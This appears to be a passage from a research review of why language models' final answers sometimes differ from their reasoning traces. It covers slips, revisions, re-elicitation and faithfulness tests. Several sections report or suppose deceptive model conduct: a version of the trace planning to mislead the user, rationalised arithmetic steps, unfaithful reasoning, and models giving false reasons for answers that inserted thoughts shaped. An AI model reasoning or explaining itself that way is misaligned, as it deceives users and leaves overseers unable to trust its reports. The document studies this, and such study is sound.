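Training on checkable answers seems to reduce copying errors further. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that errors in copying probabilities from the problem generally fell after such training, while arithmetic errors fell only a little. A language model counted the errors, and a human check disagreed with it on 5 of 30 copying judgements. If the result also holds for copying into the answer line, such errors should be rare in current reasoning models.

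On a multiple-choice test, the model also has to match its result to a letter. Suppose 148,535 is option B, the trace ends with "so the product is 148,535", and the model answers C. It has failed at a lookup that it never wrote down. If the trace had ended with "which is option B", answering C would be a copying error. Both slips are harder to recognise than a transposed digit, because a wrong letter always stands for another answer that the model might have meant.

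A model may also answer with an intermediate value. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) tested this in models with one to three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by placing a subtotal from an earlier step at the end of the trace. Across 200 problems, a Qwen model gave that subtotal as its answer 86 per cent of the time and a Llama model 25 per cent. When the trace instead ended with a bare number that had not appeared before, Qwen copied it 45 per cent of the time and Llama 26 per cent. Those rates rose to 77 and 85 per cent when the number followed words like "actually it should be".

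Finally, the model may have given the right token the highest probability, but the software drew another one. The temperature setting controls how often this happens. The model gives each token a score z, and the software picks that token with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the right digit has a probability of 99 per cent and one wrong digit has the other 1 per cent. The wrong digit's probability falls to about 0.14 per cent at a temperature of 0.7 and rises to about 9 per cent at 2. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so this kind of slip can't happen.

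Other slips become permanent at temperature 0. If the model gives the wrong digit a probability of 51 per cent and the right one 49 per cent, the software will print the wrong digit every time, whereas at a temperature of 1 it would print the right one almost half the time. Turning the temperature down therefore removes errors caused by unlucky sampling, but not those where the model gives a wrong token the highest probability. Sinha and colleagues found that their results on long calculations held across temperatures, so unlucky sampling wasn't the main cause there.

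### Copying the last stated value

Small models seem to get their answer mostly from the last value that the trace states as the answer. Garcia (2026) reached this conclusion in *The Last Word Often Wins* while examining a problem with corruption studies, in which researchers put errors into part of a finished trace and measure how far accuracy falls. In worked solutions to GSM8K problems that end with "The answer is X", errors in the last third cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97 to 21 per cent, while errors in the first or middle third made almost no difference. The last third includes the stated answer, so this drop doesn't by itself show that the important calculation happens there.

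Garcia then removed the closing answer statement but kept all the steps. Errors in the last third now lowered accuracy by four points, from 96 to 92 per cent, so most of the earlier fall had come from corrupting the stated answer. A further experiment on 300 problems varied the steps and the closing statement separately. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy in per cent.

| | Right closing line | Wrong closing line |
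|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100 | 40 |
| Corrupted steps | 95 | 2 |

The closing line affected the answer far more than the steps did. In the main test of correct steps followed by a wrong closing line, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 100 per cent and Qwen 2.5-32B 1 per cent. The two smaller models were given a more forceful closing line, which exaggerates their difference from the 32B model. With the ordinary wording, the rate was 59 per cent for the 7B model, 6 per cent for the 14B and 1 per cent for the 32B. The rate therefore does fall with size within this family, although the later Qwen3-14B still followed the wrong line 48 per cent of the time.

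The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it only 2 per cent of the time. The source of the reasoning made little difference, since Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong closing line 69 per cent of the time on traces it had written itself.

The reasoning steps are still useful. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after its first step and asked for an answer, the model was right 2 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent after the full trace. The steps produce a value, and the closing statement then largely determines which value the model reports.

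*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) appears to contradict this. Removing explicit answer statements from its traces caused little or no loss of accuracy, and accuracy fell smoothly as the researchers cut more text from the end. But a model may not need a closing statement yet still follow one when it is there. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 96 per cent without the statement and usually followed a false one. Qwen 2.5-7B depended more on the statement. Without it, the model failed 121 of the 197 problems it answered correctly with it.

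In Garcia's wrong answers, the model repeats the conclusion stated in the trace, so they aren't mismatches. But the experiments do suggest where slips are likely. A trace that ends with a clear statement of the right value gives the model something easy to copy, while one that ends with a check or a subtotal may leave the wrong number in that position. If the model slips in the closing statement itself, the answer line will probably repeat the error. Garcia tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown how far this applies to the largest current models.

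### Asking for the answer again

Norman noted that catching a slip requires comparing what the person intended with what they did. Re-elicitation makes a similar comparison for a model. Researchers show the model its finished trace, ask for the answer again and see whether it changes.

In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method for predicting which answers are wrong. They keep the question and the reasoning but leave out the original answer. They then add a marker that ends the thinking, followed by the words "The final answer is", and let the same model write up to 16 more tokens at temperature 0. Leaving out the original answer matters because Garcia's results suggest that a small model might otherwise just repeat it.

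Yu and colleagues use the equation 3(x − 2) = 24 in an invented example, which they label illustrative, as they do its scores. The trace divides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, then adds 2 to get x = 10, but the model returns 8. When asked again, the model gives 10, and the method gives the response a low score because the two answers disagree. The model's confidence may not reveal the slip, because 8 is the correct result of an earlier step and the model might print it with high probability.

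The results cover six model configurations and five sets of maths problems. The second answer matched the first for 87.6 per cent of correct responses and 24.7 per cent of incorrect ones. The trace helped the method predict errors, since its predictions were worse when the model received only the question or a trace from elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues measure success by the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Re-elicitation scored 0.834, and 0.894 when combined with the model's token probabilities along the trace. Comparing eight separate solutions scored 0.878. The combined method added about 2 per cent to the running time, while generating eight solutions more than doubled it. All eight solutions agreed on a wrong answer in 243 of 7,485 unanimous cases. A vote can't distinguish these from the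 other unanimous cases, but re-elicitation scored 0.839 at doing so.

The disagreements occurred even without random sampling. When Qwen3-8B wrote both the original response and the second answer at temperature 0, the two matched on only 77.1 per cent of problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 65.4 per cent from Minerva, a set of technical ones. The text just before the answer differed between the two, and the 16-token limit may also have cut some long answers short.

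The 24.7 per cent figure does not show that the other three-quarters of incorrect responses were slips. If the trace took a wrong turn or never settled on a value, asking twice may produce two different wrong answers. Disagreement is also a poor sign of error when most answers are right. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of its answers right and Yu and colleagues' two rates apply. The answers it fails to repeat would then include right answers, making up 11.2 per cent of all responses, and wrong answers, making up 7.5 per cent. About 60 per cent of the disagreements would therefore follow a right answer. Identifying a slip requires checking that the second answer matches the trace's conclusion and that the first doesn't.

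In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) used a related method. They cut a trace at several points, had the model continue from each one, and took the most common result, which was often more accurate than the original answer. Since the model writes new reasoning each time, it can correct an error in the original trace, so this method doesn't show which value the original trace supported.

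### Recognising a slip

A typical slip varies when the model answers again, disappears on re-elicitation and favours no goal. All of these signs can mislead.

The best way to test for variation is to keep the trace fixed and sample only the answer line. If version A's trace leads to 148,535 in 97 runs out of 100 and to assorted misprints in the other three, a slip is the obvious explanation for those three. But some slips produce the same error every time. Reason stresses in his chapter that human errors take recurrent and predictable forms. For example, after a run of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, most people say that the white of an egg is the yolk. Model errors can also follow patterns. The misalignments in *AI-rithmetic* often come and go at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, possibly because of how the model divides them into tokens.

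Garcia found a stranger case by accident. When the sentence "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the closing answer statement, Qwen 2.5-7B put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers. It's hard to see what purpose the wrong sign would serve, so even an error this regular can still be a slip, though it may also have another source, such as training on problems with wrong answers attached. Inconsistent errors aren't proof of a slip either, since a model that misleads users half the time is also inconsistent.

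Re-elicitation is good at separating slips from mistakes in the reasoning. In Rao and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 4, it removed all 31 errors, even though they were all in the same direction. But some slips recur. If the trace leaves a sum undone, the model may misalign the numbers in the same way the second time, and if the trace ends on a subtotal, a small model may copy the subtotal again. Re-elicitation may also remove a lie. If researchers cut the plan to mislead the user out of version D's trace and ask again, the model may well give 148,535, as it would after a slip.

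The sign most directly relevant to lying is whether the error serves a goal, but a single case can't show whether it does. Norman once said "reputation" when he meant "representation" while discussing a speaker's work. A Freudian would say the slip revealed his concern about the speaker's reputation. Norman didn't rule that out, but he noted that the two words begin and end alike and are the same part of speech. He thought most slips have several causes.

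Even a long run of errors that all favour one side may be slips. Suppose a model that negotiates for a buyer sometimes drops a digit when it copies a price. Dropping a digit from a whole number can only make it smaller, so twenty out of twenty such errors would favour the buyer even if they were all slips. The same run would be suspicious if errors were equally likely to go either way. To test for this, researchers can give the model the same prices in a neutral condition, where it has nothing to gain from a false answer, and again when it works for the seller. If it drops digits just as often in all three conditions, the errors don't depend on whom they help, and a slip is the better explanation. If it adds digits instead when it works for the seller, a slip is no longer the better explanation.

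## Changes of mind: the right value is reached and then dropped

In version C, the trace replaces the correct value, 148,535, with 147,535, and the answer line repeats the wrong value. This differs from a slip, where the answer departs from the result the trace settled on. The output is an honest mistake unless something other than the arithmetic led the model to change its result. But a program that searched the trace for 148,535 would find it and could wrongly flag the output as a model concealing the correct result.

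### Mentioned and endorsed values

A trace mentions every value that appears in it, but endorses a value only if it gives that value as the answer to the question. Traces mention many values they never endorse, such as subtotals, options the model is trying out and numbers the user suggested.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) splits a trace into chunks at blank lines or words like "Wait" and "But", then treats the earliest chunk containing the final answer as the place where the model first arrived at it. This rule can select a chunk where the same number means something else. For example, one question asks how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". A trace that numbers the letters will contain a 3 at the third letter, when the model has found only one r.

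Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, came closer to counting endorsements. They used a language model to find every line in a trace where the reasoning model derived the quantity the question asked for. People checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94 per cent. The researchers did this for eight reasoning models, with 3,427 maths solutions from each, and compared each candidate answer with the next. In over 90 per cent of cases, the model either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2 per cent of cases.

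Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate answers, so more solutions went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Version C occurs in such traces, but it can't be common.

### The answer a model would give if stopped

Other researchers report much higher rates of lost answers because they count a right answer as reached even if the model never wrote it in its trace. They cut the trace short, force the model to answer at once, and check whether that answer is right.

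Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length and measured the model's probabilities for the answer letters at each cut. They tested five open models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 broader ones. They called a question "lost" if the model was right with no trace and wrong with the full one. This happened on 7 to 11 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions and 4 to 5 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions. Overall, the models still gained more correct answers from reasoning than they lost.

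Some apparent losses came from the measurement. About 27 per cent of Qwen3-8B's traces contained a formatting command for boxing the answer, which pushed the forced answer towards option A, so the model's measured accuracy dropped over the last 10 per cent of the trace.

An informal experiment in mid-2026 used the same method on Gemma 4-12b-it with a looser definition, counting an answer as lost if the model was right at any checkpoint and wrong at the end. The model lost the right answer on 122 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions (12.2 per cent) and 57 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions (28.8 per cent).

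Guessing can produce many such losses. If a model guessed afresh at each of nine checkpoints on a four-option question, it would pick the right letter at least once 92 per cent of the time. When the experimenter reran the questions with losses, 46.8 per cent showed a loss again, far more than in the comparison groups. But a model may guess on a hard question every time, so guessing could also explain the repeated losses. In about a quarter of the reruns, the model lost an answer it had given a probability above 0.9. That looks less like guessing, although Ballon and colleagues found that models also grow more confident in wrong answers as they reason.

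A better test would keep the trace up to the checkpoint and sample many continuations from there. If most of them ended in a wrong answer, the model was already likely to drop the right answer at that point. Even this test wouldn't show that the model had reached the right answer by more than luck.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cuts the trace much more finely, forcing an answer after every line. It defines "harmful overthinking" as cases where the model would have been right after some line, or before the first one, but ends up wrong. Qwen3 did this on 22.1 per cent of GPQA questions and 33.3 per cent of questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Another model, InternS1, did so on 20.3 and 33.3 per cent. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so its figures are imprecise.

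Caldarella and colleagues also report that stopping at the first correct point would have raised Qwen3's GPQA accuracy from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent. This restates the same finding, because the 22.1-point gain is the share of questions counted as harmful overthinking. Achieving that gain in practice would require already knowing the answers.

Qwen3's AIME traces averaged about 370 lines, so the model had hundreds of chances to produce a right answer to each question. But guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. In the study's main experiments, on models that reason about images, harmful overthinking affected 24 per cent of solved free-form questions and 11 per cent of solved multiple-choice ones. Lucky guesses should have produced the opposite pattern, because a guess is more likely to be right on a multiple-choice question.

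The distinction between written and forced answers helps explain the gap between these rates and Kang and colleagues' results. If stopped at line 30, a model may give the right answer even though its trace hasn't yet stated one, and by line 370 it may have reasoned its way to a wrong answer. Its trace would then contain no dropped conclusion. The measure also counts version A, because a trace that concludes correctly and is followed by a miscopied answer line was right just before the end. A rate of harmful overthinking therefore doesn't measure how often models revise a conclusion they have written.

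### Whether more reasoning does the damage

The Gemma experiment started from a puzzling result in a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests. Anthropic says its model Claude Opus 4.8 spends more tokens at its two highest effort settings to get better results. But on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, the model passed fewer problems at "max", the highest setting, than at "xhigh", the one below it. Anthropic's results for its Mythos models include similar drops on one coding test and one search test. A lower total doesn't show that the model had the right solutions and dropped them, because a long coding task can fail in many other ways.

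Comparing long and short traces doesn't show whether extra reasoning lowers accuracy either, because models write more when a question is hard. Ballon and colleagues found that shorter traces were more accurate but could not control for difficulty. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) avoids this problem by making models continue on the same questions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3 to 70.3 per cent as the average trace grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. So extra reasoning can lower accuracy, at least when researchers force a model to continue after it would have stopped.

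Models also continue unprompted when they already have enough to answer. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, gave 60 AIME questions to Qwen3-8B and to DS-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. They sampled 64 traces per question, treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and forced an answer from that step alone. The models went on to write about as much when this answer was right as when it was wrong. Final accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher after a right first step, so most of the extra reasoning did not undo the right answer.

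Liao and colleagues then gave the models a correct start. They took the closing explanation from a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and made the model continue from the word "Alternatively". DS-R1-Qwen-7B finished with the right answer 94.8 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 71.4 per cent. Because "Alternatively" pushed the models to look for another approach and the text no longer stated the answer, the experiment tests how well a model keeps to a good derivation, and only indirectly how often it abandons an answer it has endorsed.

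Caldarella and colleagues had a language model sort 4,842 harmful traces from the image tasks by what went wrong in the extra text. Most involved misread images or faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any test. In one case, a model correctly counted 6 missing bricks, then described a gap that wasn't there and changed its answer to 5. The new answer followed from that false observation.

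### Revisions with no reason given

Some revisions have no such reason. The clearest examples come from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to write reasoning that ended on a student's wrong answer. The prompt also included the right answer and instructed the model to write as a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake.

In the problem where 18 became 36, a saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners, then 2 more, then half of the rest, and has 5 left. Claude worked backwards to 12, which is two-thirds of the original number, and calculated 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18. It then wrote "Wait, that's not right" and gave 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36, the student's answer. The second calculation is the first in a different order, so it also equals 18, not 36.

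In another, a woman has a package of spoons, uses 3, receives 5 more and ends up with 12. Claude solved x − 3 + 5 = 12 and got x = 10. It then subtracted 6 to reach the required 4, saying that she had used 3 of her original spoons. The equation already accounts for those 3 spoons, and there is no 6 in the problem.

The researchers call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". They had another language model give the lowest score to any trace that showed it, or whose arithmetic or logic failed on the way to the required answer. Of 26,584 traces, 23.8 per cent got that score, but the two faults were not counted separately. The judging model also missed some cases. One trace that it passed had found the correct number of bracelets a woman could make, 11, then doubled it to 22 without explanation.

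A step like this could be a changed belief or a rationalisation, meaning a justification built to reach an answer chosen in advance. The judge is instructed to treat arbitrariness as the sign of a rationalisation, since an arbitrary step reflects no wrong belief. A different trace, about a car journey, is harder to classify by that test. The model worked out that a driver had to average 90 miles an hour for the rest of the trip, then said he should average 60 because he had already been driving at 60. The reasoning is bad, but a student might believe it.

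Models also write arbitrary steps when nobody has asked for a particular answer. In one of Caldarella and colleagues' examples, a model correctly found an angle of 65°, then wrote that 2x = 23° and so x = 61°. This is as baseless as turning 18 into 36. Nobody had told the model to reach 61, but if the prompt had contained that number, the same text would look like a rationalisation.

A trace can contain two kinds of evidence of rationalisation. The model may write that it needs a certain answer, or an unexplained step may produce exactly the value that the prompt supplied. The second is weaker evidence, and researchers can test it by changing the supplied value. If they change the student's answer to 40 and the trace now ends on 40, the target is causing the revision. They can also ask the question in a neutral condition, with no target. If the model then consistently answers 18, 36 was never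 its belief in the behavioural sense. Likewise, a sincere revision in one trace may leave the model's belief unchanged.

In the vacuum-cleaner case, the revision was almost certainly a rationalisation, because the prompt required 36. The prompt also included the 18, so the trace doesn't reveal any knowledge that the model was trying to conceal.

### Finding the conclusion of a wavering trace

Many traces change direction more than once, and some of those from Anthropic's models swing repeatedly between two answers. The following rule finds the conclusion without requiring a judgement about why the trace wavered:

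1. Hide the final answer, and mark each place where the trace gives a value as the answer to the question. Leave out subtotals, assumptions, options under consideration and values that the model only plans to print.
2. Cross out a value if the trace later rejects it or endorses a different one. Starting a check is not a rejection.
3. If one value is left, that is the trace conclusion.

A trace that never endorses a value has no conclusion, as in version B. A trace is undetermined if it endorsed something but leaves no single value standing. Here is how the rule applies to some possible endings for 487 × 305:

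| How the trace ends | What to record |
|---|---|
| It gives 148,535, starts a check and stops | 148,535 |
| It gives 148,535, then recalculates and gives 147,535 | 147,535 |
| It gives 148,535, then plans to tell the user 147,535 | 148,535 |
| It gives 148,535, then says this is wrong and stops | Undetermined |
| It says the product is either 148,535 or 147,535 | Undetermined |
| It gives the partial products and stops | No conclusion |

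A trace should also count as undetermined if careful readers disagree after applying the rule, or if only a summary of the trace is available.

Readers can probably agree on most cases. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled each step in 31 traces with its role, such as assumption or check, and their annotators agreed closely. They also found that these roles don't reflect which steps causally affect which. The rule therefore identifies what a trace concludes, but not whether that conclusion produced the answer.

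Re-elicitation works very well on settled traces, but it may not work as well on undetermined ones. When Kang and colleagues cut traces off at a candidate answer and had the model finish, the answer changed in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases. They had selected traces that ended correctly and had given the right answer more than six times, which are among the least likely to waver.

A strong model may also solve the problem again instead of following the trace. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, the researchers removed the last lines of students' flawed solutions and told models to continue without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 70.4 per cent of the time and the student's answer 21.6 per cent. If a model did the same with a wavering trace, the trace would appear to support the right value, and an honest revision would look like a mismatch between the trace and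 the final answer.

Reporting undetermined traces as a separate group is safer. If 2 per cent of outputs are clear mismatches and another 3 per cent have an undetermined trace and a wrong answer, the mismatch rate is between 2 and 5 per cent.

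## Unfaithful reasoning: what a mismatch shows about where the answer came from

Suppose the trace consistently gives 148,535, but the answer line reads 147,535. The model may have got 147,535 some other way, without using the multiplication in the trace. Researchers call such a trace unfaithful. Some mismatches do happen this way, but a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the trace was unfaithful.

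### Faithfulness and consistency

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the program never used.

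Consistency is easier to check than faithfulness, because it only requires comparing the trace's conclusion with the final answer. Checking faithfulness requires comparing the trace with a process inside the model, which reading the trace can't reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on people's opinions of an explanation, since those measure plausibility. They also argue against using the correct answers in these tests, because researchers should be able to test explanations of a model's errors as well as its successes. A trace that correctly derives 148,535 is no more likely to be faithful just because 148,535 is correct.

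They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so no explanation would meet a strict standard. The trace for 487 × 305 implies that the model calculated 2,435 and 146,100, added them, and based its answer on the sum. A wrong answer line mainly casts doubt on whether the model based its answer on the sum. The model may well have done the multiplication exactly as written.

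### The argument from disagreement

The case for calling every mismatch unfaithful goes like this:

1. If the written reasoning had produced the answer, the two would agree.
2. They disagree.
3. So something else produced the answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a careful reader can check the second. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, which is false in several ordinary situations.

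One is a slip. In version A, the trace ends on 148,535 and the answer line reads 148,355. The model could have copied its answer from the trace and swapped two digits, in which case the answer still depended on the trace. The wrong answer supports this explanation, because a separate calculation might land near 148,535 but would rarely produce the same digits with two neighbours swapped.

The premise also fails for incomplete derivations such as version B. In Bao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's multiplication answers depended on traces that left the last addition undone, and many of the answers were wrong. A researcher who counts such cases as mismatches can easily mistake unfinished arithmetic for unfaithful reasoning.

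Finally, a model can use its trace and still give a different answer because something else outweighs it. Suppose a user insists that the product is 147,535. The trace might raise the probability of 148,535 from 5 to 45 per cent while the user's remark keeps 147,535 at 50 per cent. The model will most likely print 147,535, although the trace had a large effect. Researchers call this pattern "unfaithful capitulation", but whether the trace is unfaithful depends on what it contains. A trace that never mentions the user's remark leaves out the deciding influence, but one that gives the remark as the reason for the answer can be faithful even though its arithmetic ends on a different number.

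A mismatch therefore does not prove unfaithfulness, but it is evidence of it, because answers from another source will differ from the trace more often than answers copied from it. The strength of that evidence depends on how common each kind of answer is. Suppose a model misprints 0.6 per cent of the answers it takes from its traces, while answers from other sources differ from the trace 30 per cent of the time. Other sources then account for about a third of the mismatches if they supply 1 per cent of all answers, and 72 per cent if they supply 5 per cent.

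A trace shouldn't count as unfaithful just because it doesn't record a slip. The slip is part of the process, but it happens after the trace ends, so no trace could record it.

### Unfaithful traces that match the answer

A trace can also be unfaithful when it matches the answer. In the vacuum-cleaner problem, Claude Sonnet 4 changed a correct 18 to the 36 that the prompt required. If it had then given 36 as its final answer, the trace and the answer would have matched, even though the number came from the prompt and not from the calculation shown.

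Reasoning can also be unfaithful without a mismatch. A model that always adjusted its working to fit an answer chosen in advance would have a mismatch rate of zero. To find out whether a trace influenced an answer, researchers have to run an experiment, for example by editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed several such tests. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences.

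In the first test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model gave its eventual answer after one sentence, the rest of the trace didn't change the result. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the full trace changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model writes it after the answer is settled.

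In another test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one AQuA problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 per cent. The mistake clearly influenced the answer, even though the answer didn't match the calculated value. The question sets ranked in almost the same order on this test as they did when the trace was cut short.

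The researchers also checked whether the useful information was in the wording rather than the stated reasoning. They had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, then let the original model finish. They didn't reword the end because it nearly always states the answer, which rewording would preserve. Accuracy hardly changed, so the wording probably didn't carry a hidden message. Replacing the whole trace with dots gave no benefit over no trace, so the extra computing time wasn't responsible either.

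Larger models usually depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, dependence also fell as models grew and as the sums got easier, probably because a model that can already do a sum has less need of the written steps.

These tests measure influence, which is only part of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning. They also point out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. For example, a student who knows the answer on sight may still write down the correct reason for it.

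### Changing the conclusion

A more direct test for mismatches is to change the trace's conclusion and see whether the answer changes too. Xiong and colleagues did this with six open reasoning models on GPQA Diamond and 88 factual questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They took finished traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B and changed the endings. Some traces now ended with a bare statement that a different option was correct, and others with an argument for that option written by GPT-4o-mini. The models then answered either immediately or after writing an explanation.

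Smaller models tended to follow the bare statement more often than larger ones did. Garcia found a similar difference on school maths. When answering immediately on GPQA, DS-R1-Qwen-7B gave the newly stated answer 77 per cent of the time, its 32-billion-parameter counterpart 40 per cent, and QwQ-32B 12 per cent. When the draft gave a reasoned argument, the rates were 39, 63 and 28 per cent respectively, so the two larger models changed their answers more often when given a reason.

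Xiong and colleagues also found that allowing an explanation before the answer changed 16 to 51 per cent of GPQA answers, depending on the model. In one example about Tunisia, the draft ended on option B. QwQ-32B answered B when it had to respond immediately, but when it could explain first, it argued against B and answered A. The researchers count this as an inconsistency between draft and answer. Under the definitions used here it is a revision, like version C, because the final answer matches the reasoning just before it. The rates for immediate answers are therefore a better guide to true mismatches.

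Training on rewards for right answers seems to weaken the influence of an altered conclusion. Skywork-OR1-32B, which its developers trained this way starting from DS-R1-Qwen-32B, followed the altered conclusion in 30 per cent of cases on GPQA and 50 per cent on MMLU, compared with 41 and 82 per cent for the original model. But it may be reasonable to ignore a conclusion that contradicts all the reasoning before it, and Xiong and colleagues note that departing from the draft can improve accuracy.

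### When the model settles on an answer

Researchers can also look inside the model while it writes the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses the logit lens, which converts the model's internal activity at a given point into probabilities for the next token. After each step of the trace, the researchers checked whether the right answer had a probability above 0.3, which they treated as internal commitment. They then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text.

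A step counts as aligned if the model has committed to an answer and the answer has appeared in the text, or if neither has happened yet. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model commits at step 3, and the answer first appears at step 9. Steps 3 to 8 are misaligned, so alignment is 40 per cent. Average alignment across nine open models and seven sets of reasoning questions was 61.9 per cent. The most common problem, at 58 per cent of flagged events, was text that continued after the internal signal had stopped changing.

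Alignment could be low even when accuracy was high. DS-R1-Qwen-32B answered 98.3 per cent of ProsQA planning problems correctly, but its alignment was 33 per cent. Checking whether the final answers matched the traces would not have revealed the low alignment.

The measure counts the right answer as reached when it first appears in the text, even if the trace is only listing the options. It also tracks only the probability of the right answer. If the model had settled on 147,535 before writing a correct multiplication, the measure would show weak commitment to 148,535 but wouldn't reveal the commitment to 147,535. The measure therefore gives good reason to doubt that traces show when an answer forms, but it can't identify the source of a wrong answer.

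### Reasoning put into the model's trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. They then began the reasoning trace with an inserted thought telling the model to leave him out. Some of these thoughts gave a mild reason, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. The test covered 50 lists and 45,000 responses.

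The expected name appeared more than 99 per cent of the time without the inserted thought, but only 7 to 44 per cent of the time with it, depending on the model and the reason. The traces clearly affected the answers. However, the questions had no single right answer, so the models could name someone other than Einstein without being wrong, whereas any answer other than 148,535 to the arithmetic problem would be an error.

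The researchers then asked the models why they had left the name out. DeepSeek R1 gave the thought as its reason 5 per cent of the time when the thought was extreme and 35 per cent when it was mild. The rates were 18 and 71 per cent for Qwen3-235B, and 1 and 14 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Otherwise the models typically gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to represent a range of fields.

Some of these rates may be too low. The number of follow-up questions suggests that the researchers asked about every list, including those that still contained the name. DeepSeek R1 kept the name in 44 per cent of lists after a mild thought. If none of those responses counted as admissions, the admission rate among lists that left the name out would be 63 per cent rather than 35. This correction makes little difference to the extreme cases.

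In this experiment, the trace contained the cause of the omission, but the later explanation usually didn't. So asking a model why it answered 147,535 after a trace that ends on 148,535 is a poor way to learn the cause of the mismatch.

### When the trace conflicts with other evidence

Whether an answer follows the trace also depends on how researchers ask for it. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested this by changing the evidence after a model had finished reasoning. They edited a passage, for example to give Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace, and had the model write a trace from it. They then restored the original passage and asked for the answer, so the trace and the passage supported different answers. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with the original passage and then switching to the edited one.

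In one set-up, called continuation, the model answered directly after the trace, as if it had just finished thinking. In the other, the model received a separate request with the trace and then the passage in the user's message, and answered without further reasoning. Both set-ups used the same traces and passages. The table shows how often the answer followed the current passage, and how many percentage points of accuracy the trace added when it agreed with the passage. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

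| Questions and model | Followed passage: continuation | Followed passage: separate request | Gain from trace: continuation | Gain from trace: separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 11.8 | 62.1 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5 | 59.5 | 14.4 | 19.0 |
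| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 10.7 | 40.7 | 14.1 | 9.6 |

The separate request raised the rate of following the passage by 30 to 61 points, while the benefit of having the trace differed by less than 5 points between set-ups. Deleting the trace, the most basic of the tests above, would therefore find little difference between the two set-ups. It shows whether a trace helps, but not whether the model will follow the trace when another source disagrees.

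Much of the difference came from the order of the text. When Li, Shi and Li put the trace after the passage in the separate request, the gap shrank by 60 to 91 per cent for Gemma and Qwen, and by less for gpt-oss-20b. Telling Qwen to check its trace against the passage didn't help. It followed the outdated trace in 74 per cent of HotpotQA conflicts with this instruction and 72 per cent without it. But when Qwen was allowed to reason afresh, it followed the passage 87 per cent of the time.

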